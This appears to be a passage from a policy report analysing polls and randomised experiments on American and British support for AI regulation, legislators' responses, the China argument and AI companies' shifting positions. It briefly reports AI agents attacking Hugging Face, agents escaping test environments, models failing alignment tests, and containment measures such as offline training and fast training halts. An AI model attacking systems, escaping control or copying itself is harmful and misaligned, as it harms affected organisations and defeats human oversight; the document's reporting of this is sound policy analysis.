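The institute attributes the whole range to framing, but some of it comes from substance. National-security testing is a different policy from mandatory standards, and a voter can reasonably prefer one to the other. A question about local data centres gives a cleaner measure, because the institute kept the wording of the ban and changed only the alternative. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When it was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety standards, 38% chose the ban, a difference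 of 19 points.

The effect was larger still for a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. When asked to compare, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but 21% chose it over mandatory standards. If people answered consistently, at least 42% of voters would prefer the ban to no regulation but wouldn't choose it over standards. This matters in a legislature, where opponents of a ban can propose standards instead. The pattern fits Leicht's fear that a weak rule will satisfy people who asked for a strong one.

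The institute got its highest figures from a third kind of question, which asked people whether they agreed with a statement. 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and these included no drawbacks or alternative policies. The second statement is close to the ban that only 21% chose over standards, so the 82% may overstate support for a moratorium.

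The order of questions can also influence the answers. In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a question about making AI companies prove their systems are safe before release comes right after one that mentions biological and nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users. Reading about those dangers first probably made respondents more likely to demand proof of safety.

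Some results hardly depend on the wording. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% said "too quickly" even with a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. AP-NORC found 64%, with nearly everyone else choosing "about right" or "too slow". Those who chose "not sure" seem to be people who would otherwise have called the pace acceptable.

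Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked different questions about AI in general and found more people negative than positive in every one. The size of the gap depended on the wording, mostly on the middle option. When Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

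### Who answers the polls and who pays for them

Roser left out polls that rely on opt-in panels, which anyone can join, often for small rewards. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel, 3% of that age group agreed.

The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels for its poll. It gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, and in 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its questions, with similar results. This is only partly reassuring, because YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers. The institute's overall figures are close to those from random samples, but its figures for subgroups are less dependable. It found concern about AI rose steeply with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over, whereas AP-NORC, using a random sample and different questions, found people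 under 30 more concerned than people over 60.

Groups that want AI regulation, including the Future of Life Institute and Demand Progress, paid for many of the polls. This is a reason to read the questions closely, but these polls don't seem to have found unusually high support. The strongest support for a specific early rule, 86%, came from Quinnipiac rather than an advocacy group. An interested sponsor has more influence over which questions get asked and whether disappointing results are published than over the answers.

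All of these polls surveyed Americans, and they can't tell us whether voters in other countries would accept the same rules.

### How much voters care

Voters rank AI far below the cost of living, although its ranking rose quickly in 2026. Navigator Research, which polls on national politics and publishes messaging advice, asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share who chose AI tripled in ten months. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% health care.

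Far fewer people pick AI when they can choose only one or two issues. In a July poll of voters for the news outlet Puck (2026), 2% called AI the most important issue and another 2% put it second.

| Poll | Question | Date | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | Top five priorities | December 2025 | 7% |
| Navigator Research | Top five priorities | August 2026 | 11% |
| Navigator Research | Top five priorities | September 2026 | 16% |
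| Navigator Research | Top five priorities | October 2026 | 21% |
| Puck | First or second issue | July 2026 | 4% |

About 70% of Navigator's increase came in the two months after August, when Jacob Coxon resigned, the Senate began questioning OpenAI and an election campaign was under way. The timing suggests that the incidents and warnings raised salience, though the campaign may have too.

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't treat it as a priority. *The Argument*, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. Of all the voters polled, 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

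Subtracting that quarter from the 27% leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and gave AI priority. They made up roughly a third of the people who had AI in their top two, though rounding makes that fraction uncertain. Most voters who cared strongly about AI in early summer therefore seem to have been thinking of something other than extinction. A legislator who wanted to please them might do better with a bill on jobs or data centres than with the imaginary Model Containment Act.

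The title's "don't care" is probably too harsh. Some people may think extinction is likely but far off, or that nobody can prevent it. Others may have said "likely" without thinking about it much, since their answer had no consequences for them.

Asking voters how urgent an issue is gives a very different impression from asking them to rank issues, because they can call many issues urgent without putting them first. In a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, nearly eight in ten called AI regulation extremely or very urgent. But AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). The September poll is unlikely to have played AI down, since its sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate known for supporting AI regulation.

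For the years since 2023, there is better evidence on concern about AI than on its salience. A survey by the Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 77% of voters were concerned that AI would take American jobs, up from 68% in June 2023. Seven of those nine points came after July 2025. Roser notes that the ratio of Americans more concerned than excited about AI to those more excited than concerned rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. The steepest growth is in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, in the share of people who name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction. These findings suggest that people were worried about AI well before many of them made it a priority.

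### Parties and trust

Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers to the main questions in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. In both parties, 72% supported mandatory tests before release. Republicans were more likely to support export controls (72% to 61%), and Democrats were more likely to support government-led standards (67% to 61%).

The parties may have moved apart since then. In a poll in late May and early June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" in September. Different pollsters' figures aren't strictly comparable, but a widening gap would make sense because President Trump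 had by then opposed slowing AI down, and voters often adopt their party leader's position once they learn it. In October, most Republicans still wanted more regulation (61% in Navigator's poll and 68% in the University of Southern California's).

Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. The results also depend on the wording of the question. A Fox News poll in April, described by Balara (2026) in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, had the Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%. That leaves only 3% for any other answer, so many people who trust neither party must have picked one when pressed. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage in September, which may also include many people who trust neither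 party.

The Annenberg center asked in early 2026 whether Kamala Harris, the losing Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, so AI regulation was non-partisan only in comparison with the other areas. Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, thinks either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach.

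A conditional rule, which takes effect only when a set trigger is reached, would have to overcome public doubt about the government. Most Americans don't expect government policy to ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies. The public might therefore accept a conditional rule more readily if outside auditors, rather than officials or developers, decide when the trigger has been reached.

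### From answers to votes

The drawbacks that pollsters mention are usually mild. In the Quinnipiac poll, the drawback of safety standards was slower AI development, which most respondents wanted anyway. In a Fox News poll described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara 2025), eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, but the word "careful" makes that option easy to agree with.

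Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) points out a gap in the Quinnipiac results. In the poll, 81% of respondents said safety should come before innovation and 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China, but the results don't show which they would give up if they had to choose. Opponents of a real bill would force that choice. They might also bring up medicine, since half of Navigator's respondents picked health and science as one of the two things about AI that made them most hopeful. A harder test of support would be to ask whether people would accept a rule that delayed a promising treatment by a year. Experiments that show people opponents' arguments can give some idea of how much support would remain.

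Low salience also limits how many votes a legislator can lose by ignoring the polls. Suppose a member of Congress votes against the Model Containment Act in a district where 300,000 people vote. If 4% of them rank AI first or second, as in Puck's poll, that is 12,000 people. If three-quarters of those want more regulation, and one in ten of that group would switch to her opponent over this vote, she loses 900 supporters. Her opponent gains the same 900, so her margin shrinks by 1,800 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. The switching rate is invented and may be too high, because many of those voters would never have supported her. If the share who rank AI that high were three times as large, as it was in Navigator's broader question, her margin would shrink by 1.8 points, enough to decide a close race.

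## Experiments on messages about AI risk

A poll can't show whether reading warnings about AI makes people more supportive of regulation, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read them. An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who sees the message. Suppose a computer picks 1,000 people at random to read a warning and another 1,000 to read nothing. The two groups will be much alike in age, politics and earlier worries, so if 66% of the readers want a law and 60% of the others do, the warning is the likely cause of the difference. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points between groups of that size.

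Researchers usually question participants a few minutes after showing them the message, without presenting any counterarguments in between. The experiments therefore measure how a message affects people who have just read it with some care, and few voters will ever give an argument about AI that much attention.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings have long said that these warnings draw attention away from biased decisions, fake videos and other harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British, between February and June 2024. Each group read five headlines with their opening lines, all about catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits, except for a control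 group that saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

On a five-point scale of what AI could cause, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of existential risk by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms on the same scale also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase is not significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three experiments.

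The best evidence for the critics came from the second experiment, in which readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment found no significant effect.

In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equally serious if they happened. The similar seriousness ratings are strange if taken literally, but they may mean that people have trouble using a ten-point scale to rate an outcome they can't picture.

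So a campaigner who talks about extinction probably doesn't make her listeners care less about deepfakes. She could still divert a legislature's attention from them, because committees have limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human-like, notes that the experiments don't show the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about petitions and AI policies, but their article's main findings cover ratings of risk, not those answers.

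### Which harms move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can rate everything as important.

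Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came third, inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

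Everyone saw messages on many themes, and there was no control group that saw none, so random assignment supports weaker conclusions here than in a normal experiment. The scores rank the messages against one another, but they can't show whether any message would have an effect. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, which people aren't very good at. Jobs was the highest-scoring theme. People in focus groups also cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

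Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why messages about extinction do badly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They say they have no direct experimental evidence for any of these in the case of AI. Avoiding thoughts of death can't be the whole explanation, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better. The test also took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the share of Americans who name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction has risen since.

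A British trial by the research group Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* describes the plan, which was to show different AI harms to different parts of a representative sample and see who would sign a petition or join a campaign. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, reports the results from March 2026. The Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to each read about one kind of harm. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

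Messages about extinction came last in both the United States and Britain, under quite different methods, so that result looks fairly solid. The order of the top messages is less solid. The message about jobs did best in the United States, where nobody tested an environmental message, but only moderately well in Britain. If the Lab's index simply sets the highest-scoring harm to 100, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that it persuaded a seventh as many people.

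The post also reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Campaigners have reason to be cautious about treating anger as the cause, because the Lab randomised the harm people read about, not how angry they became. The people who became angry may already have been more willing to sign something.

### Fear and hope

Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation that compared frightening and hopeful messages about AI risk. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One read a frightening article about catastrophic AI risk, another read a hopeful article that stressed promising work on safety, a third read an article that moved from fear to hope, and the fourth was a control group.

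The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers rated existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and its readers were a third as likely as the control group to rate it extremely low. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

The pattern was different for a federal agency that would approve AI systems much as the FDA approves medicines. All three articles raised support for it. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three weren't significant. With about 300 people in each group, only large differences were likely to be detected. For a yes-or-no question, an experiment of that size will usually miss a gap of less than about 8 percentage points.

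Roniger thinks the hopeful article did as well as it did because readers found it more credible and came away believing that regulation could work. This explanation fits common sense, since people who are only frightened may want everything to stop, but they have to believe in an agency before they will support one. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the articles' overall effects, because Roniger measured credibility and emotion after people read the articles rather than assigning them. The articles also differed in more than mood, as Roniger acknowledged in reply to a reader, and the dissertation tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses.

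In the same reply, Roniger noted that Republicans already saw more risk than others but were less supportive of AI regulation. A more alarming message would therefore not address what makes them less supportive. It is also easy to alarm people. The forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern among the people who read it.

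### Why AI had not divided voters

The largest of these experiments concerned jobs rather than catastrophe. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) investigated why political parties had given AI so little attention. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI. The statement was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economy and promised policies to match. The rest read no statement. Everyone then answered whether politicians should intervene and whether they themselves would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

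In the group that read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows the change each statement caused, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Gives job losses as an argument | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

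The paper's subtitle, that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, is true only of the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what a campaigner for regulation would use, left willingness to sign roughly unchanged.

The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. The optimistic statement swayed pessimists and the pessimistic one swayed mostly optimists, so opinions converged. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain the parties' silence, because a party looking for a divisive issue gains little from one that moves voters towards the middle, and nobody knows yet which voters will lose out in the long term.

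That explanation is now dated, because by the autumn of 2026 AI was an issue in the American midterms and the two parties' voters seemed to be moving apart in their views of it. An invented politician also can't sway voters the way the leader of their own party can.

Only about 3% of the sample signed on Change.org, though 43% had said they would. More than a quarter of participants in the British trial signed, but the two figures are hard to compare because Battiston and colleagues' respondents had to wait until the end of the survey and then follow a link to another website, where their signatures were public. Supporters of an actual campaign have to go to at least that much trouble.

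This experiment also provides the most evidence on how long such effects last. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any particular policy. Events in the meantime, including Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government, may have affected the results. Still, reading one statement once seems to have no effect that a legislator would notice by the next session. None of these experiments tests the effect of repeating a message for months, as a campaign does.

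### A real incident in place of a forecast

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial as they listen to show how favorably they respond to each line. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

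The script covered current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then possible catastrophes, then six policies. In July, it supported the section on catastrophes with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. What had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

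The incident had been major news for weeks by then, at least among people who follow AI. Evidently, a voter in a focus group can be unaware of an incident that is well known in Washington.

This is much weaker evidence than an experiment. The groups were small, and participants were not randomly assigned to the July or August sessions. No group heard the new script without the attack, and Engagious had changed other lines too, including an open admission that the risks sound like science fiction. The purpose of the work was to find a persuasive case for safety rules. Participants also heard a script for the other side and found it unconvincing, but it was mostly about miraculous progress in health, food and the economy, and an actual opponent would choose better arguments.

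The result fits Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor's finding that information about past losses from natural disasters can raise support for preparedness, even without a forecast. This is only partly good news for early regulation of AI, because if people need a real event before they believe in a danger, the most persuasive message becomes available only after something has gone wrong. But the Hugging Face attack did limited damage, so a rule that followed it could still come before a serious loss of control.

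### Timing and competition with China

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which some people judge a law passed before a harm and others judge the same law passed after it. Evidence on competition with China is nearly as scarce. In the dial tests, some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so they objected more to the scope of the rules than to having rules at all.

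The closest large experiment studied general trade-offs in AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China, in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. They randomly varied whether each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, put government or technology companies in charge, and set national or international rules. Because these features varied independently, they could work out how much each one contributed to a proposal's success.

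People chose proposals that aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those that aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap roughly four times as large as for either of the other features. The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States and was not statistically significant in China. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and the Chinese preferred national ones, while some other countries leaned towards international rules. The American and Chinese publics, whose agreement would matter most for a worldwide limit on AI, were therefore among the least interested in international rules.

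Support for safety probably shrinks when innovation is a real alternative and not just a phrase in the question. The 12-point gap looks modest beside the 86% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they supported safety standards even if these slowed AI down, although the two figures measure different things and the gap would be larger without the pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. The proposals dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and war. Koonin considers such rules on use feasible anyway, and support for them is weak evidence of support for limits on building more capable models. Respondents were also not told that a rival might pull ahead.

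An experiment on both questions would be easy to design. All participants would read the same description of the imaginary Model Containment Act. Half would read that no AI system had yet escaped human control and caused a disaster, and half would read a fictional report of one that had. Within each group, a random half would also read that China had no similar law. About 3,000 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of either timing or mentioning China. Testing whether mentioning China reduces support five points more before a disaster than after one would take about 12,500, which is expensive but still fewer than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

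### Support for which rules?

If people respond to concerns about jobs, children and electricity bills but not extinction, campaigners might use those concerns to win rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend roughly this. They argue that outrage over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, which governments could later extend to catastrophic risks. The LessWrong post cites a British precedent. The death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful content on Instagram, helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers much more than that kind of content.

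Trippenbach and colleagues warn that such campaigns could get no further than age limits and parental controls, or could provoke a backlash from industry. The post says its least proven claim is that these rules overlap with what frontier AI needs.

Experiments on everyday harms give some reason for doubt. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, the pessimistic statement about jobs made people want politicians to act, but it had little effect on which policies they wanted. Support for constraints on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education rose by similar small amounts whichever statement people had read. The list of policies did not include an early rule on future systems.

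More specific messages seem to produce more specific demands, and people appear to want rules about the harm a message describes. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and co-authors (2025), who showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In an online experiment on AI's use of energy, Brodeur and co-authors found that negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies.

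How much such rules would help against later dangers depends on the kind of rule. A duty to report incidents or admit auditors works both for chatbots that harm teenagers and for agents that escape their test environments. Safety tests carry over less well, because checking how a chatbot talks to a distressed fifteen-year-old doesn't show whether the model can copy itself to another computer. Harm to teenagers gives no grounds for a duty to stop training a dangerous model.

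In dial tests in July, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, incident reports and a "kill switch" for a crisis. Conservatives were more receptive to these specific measures than to the idea of "more regulation". If that held up in a proper experiment, campaigners could win agreement for an early rule by proposing that specific rule rather than regulation in general, and they wouldn't need to convince anybody about extinction.

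But agreement is easy to get, as the polls had already shown for safety tests. She needs people who will act on it, and a message about a different harm may lead them to support a different bill. A message that mobilises fewer people can therefore do more for the early rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people read about chatbots and children, and 100 of them sign a petition, 80 for a bill on children's chatbots and 20 for the Model Containment Act. Another 1,000 people read about loss of control, and only 40 sign, but 30 of them choose the Act.

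A researcher could find out fairly cheaply whether the real numbers look like this by randomising the harm, as the Social Change Lab did, and then offering two petitions with different bills attached.

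## Officials, companies and campaign money

A petition matters only if it influences people who can pass or block a law. Researchers know much less about those people than about voters, because there are few of them and they seldom answer surveys.

### How legislators respond to information about AI

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether stories or expert information do more to interest lawmakers in AI policy. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people, which avoided the problem of low response. Each legislator received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing rivalry between the United States and China.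 Others offered neutral information and a fact sheet. The control message only described the think tank.

A legislator counted as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, signed up for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 10% of legislators had engaged with the control message (an invented figure), about 13% would have engaged with either of the others.

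Schiff and Schiff (2024) report that legislators engaged more if their legislature had more staff and resources, or if their state had not yet passed any AI laws. Messages about ethics worked as well as messages about the economy in both parties. But in Schiff's study of Congress, legislators' attention followed public discussion of AI only when that discussion was about the economy. Perhaps legislators will read about the ethics of AI without feeling pressure from voters to act.

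Clicks are weak evidence of how legislators would vote, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT. The published accounts describe stories about present harms and foreign competition, not catastrophe. A campaigner can reasonably conclude that legislators will take an interest without a technical briefing, but not that a story about loss of control would win their support.

Surveys of officials reach far fewer people. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, received responses from 129 state legislators in 44 states, under 2% of the national total. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The study also examined legislative debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to see how an issue that had seemed bipartisan becomes partisan.

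Voting records include legislators who would not answer a survey. Starting from 181 state AI bills, Chinnu Parinandi and co-authors studied legislators' votes and found that Democrats and liberals were more likely to support consumer protection rules. But Parinandi told the Niskanen Center that the study was already dated because its data end in 2022. Local officials seem to have changed their minds soon afterwards. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed them in 2022 and again in 2023, and found that Republican support for government oversight of AI had grown towards a majority.

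In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has tried persuading lawmakers one at a time. By May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 of them on the risk of extinction from AI, and by that December more than 100 had publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, which Britain still lacked. That is a good result for a small group, and it suggests that many politicians had never discussed the risk before. But it is weak evidence about the rest of Parliament, whose two houses have more than 1,400 members. Lawmakers who accept a meeting with a campaign group are more open to its message than those who don't reply, and a backbencher risks little by signing a statement.

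### What experts want and what they expect

Experts often favour measures that they don't think governments will adopt. In spring 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues invited 203 specialists in European AI policy to take part in a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that tries to bring out disagreements among experts (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). Only 22 answered in the first round and 19 in the second, for a total of 29 different people, or 14% of those invited. Most were academics, think-tank staff or EU policymakers, and hardly any came from industry.

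The experts rated how desirable and how likely several developments were. Some 86% considered strong international institutions for governing AI by 2030 desirable, but only 28% considered them likely. The question closest to early regulation of frontier models was whether governments would severely restrict the development and release of ever more capable models for safety reasons within a few years. About half considered this desirable, and 9% considered it likely.

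In a group of 22, 9% is two people, so the exact figures mean little. The gap is still informative because the panel's bias should have narrowed it. People from universities and campaign groups tend to have more faith in regulation than company lawyers do, yet even they didn't expect strict rules. They were right about Europe, at least by the time the study appeared.

Ojanen and colleagues think talk of an "AI race" helps explain the pessimism, because governments may rule out a policy they agree is desirable if it seems to mean losing the race. They also cite Jean-Claude Juncker, a former president of the European Commission, who said that leaders know what to do but not how to win re-election after doing it. They think elections matter less for AI than for most issues, because a few private companies largely set the pace of development.

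The panel agreed most on less dramatic questions. Four in five disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself. One respondent said that developers in Britain had promised the government early access to models for testing and then hadn't provided it. When asked what would keep the EU's AI Act useful as technology changes, 84% said money and staff for enforcement were important, a larger share than for any feature of the law's wording. The imaginary Model Containment Act failed because it lacked money for enforcement.

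### The argument from competition with China

Opponents of early rules most often argue that rules would let China take the lead in AI. When the super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025, it promised to oppose policies that would stifle innovation or help China overtake the United States, according to Fortune (2025). (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had already made international dominance a goal, and the Brennan Center (2025) notes that much of the plan echoed industry lobbyists. In September 2026, Trump cited the lead over China when he refused to slow AI development.

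The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The rule would slow American developers by a meaningful amount.
- Chinese developers would not slow down as well.
- Being ahead brings a large and lasting advantage.
- That advantage is worth more than the safety lost by hurrying.

Whether the first assumption holds depends on the rule. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a law requires three weeks of testing before each release. The tests delay the product, but researchers can keep working on the next model, so the technical lead hardly changes. A duty to stop training a dangerous model, like the one in the first draft of the Model Containment Act, would directly reduce the lead. A rule requiring companies to guard their models' weights properly could even extend it by preventing rivals from stealing and copying the models.

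The third assumption is harder to assess. Ojanen and colleagues trace it to the idea that whoever first builds AI as capable as people will gain a decisive advantage, and they point out that the companies promoting this idea often use it to argue against oversight. That is a good reason for suspicion, though the companies could still be right. The military worry is serious for cyberattack, where AI already gives attackers an advantage. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a country gains nothing by being the first to build a system that nobody can control.

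The best argument for the second assumption is Koonin's objection that democracies would comply openly while authoritarian states cheated. But China has AI rules, and on paper they already cover loss of control. People in the American debate often treat Chinese restraint as impossible without asking what China's government would want in return.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, two months after agreeing to share information about AI dangers. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account of the meeting that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reported an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included it. Neither country accepted a limit on what its companies may build. An American legislator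 can now point out that the president is discussing restraint with China, which helps to get a bill a hearing, but she still can't promise that China will follow.

It isn't clear that the argument about China persuades legislators more than other arguments do. In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, economic and geopolitical messages, including one about China, engaged state legislators no more than messages about social harm. But the experiment took place in 2021, and state legislators have less responsibility for national security than members of Congress do.

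### How companies' positions have moved

AI companies have never agreed on regulation, and several have changed their positions. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most capable models. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later, Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53. By September 2026, OpenAI was asking for mandatory federal rules and backing some state ones, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had opposed even the July letter on pacing AI research.

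Some companies also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused training twice over incidents with its agents, then tightened its procedures. In November, the company said it trains its most capable models without live internet access, has a central system that can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and reviews each model before staff may use it and again before release. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief said this was because the model fell short in tests of alignment, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. A successor came out in November.

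On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

These steps came before any system could permanently escape human control, but it is uncertain how much time they gained. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its delay doesn't bind any rival.

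A company that has halted training, reviewed a model before release and kept agents off the internet can hardly object that a law requiring these measures would be unworkable. But companies now take these measures voluntarily, and one under pressure from a faster competitor might drop them.

### Concern and self-interest

A fixed cost is easier for a large company to bear than for a small one. Suppose a safety audit costs $10 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. A dominant company might therefore welcome a rule that is expensive for everyone. Gage (2026) writes in *The AI factions* that Leading the Future's backers believe regulation entrenches the companies already on top. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks the technology industry's political spending, mentions critics who suspect Anthropic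 of promoting policies that would benefit its business.

Those critics have a point about incentives, but their argument applies only to rules that reach small companies. Most of SB 53's heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they can't crush a start-up, though they might discourage one from growing past the limit. The critics also have interests of their own. Leading the Future's largest donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups.

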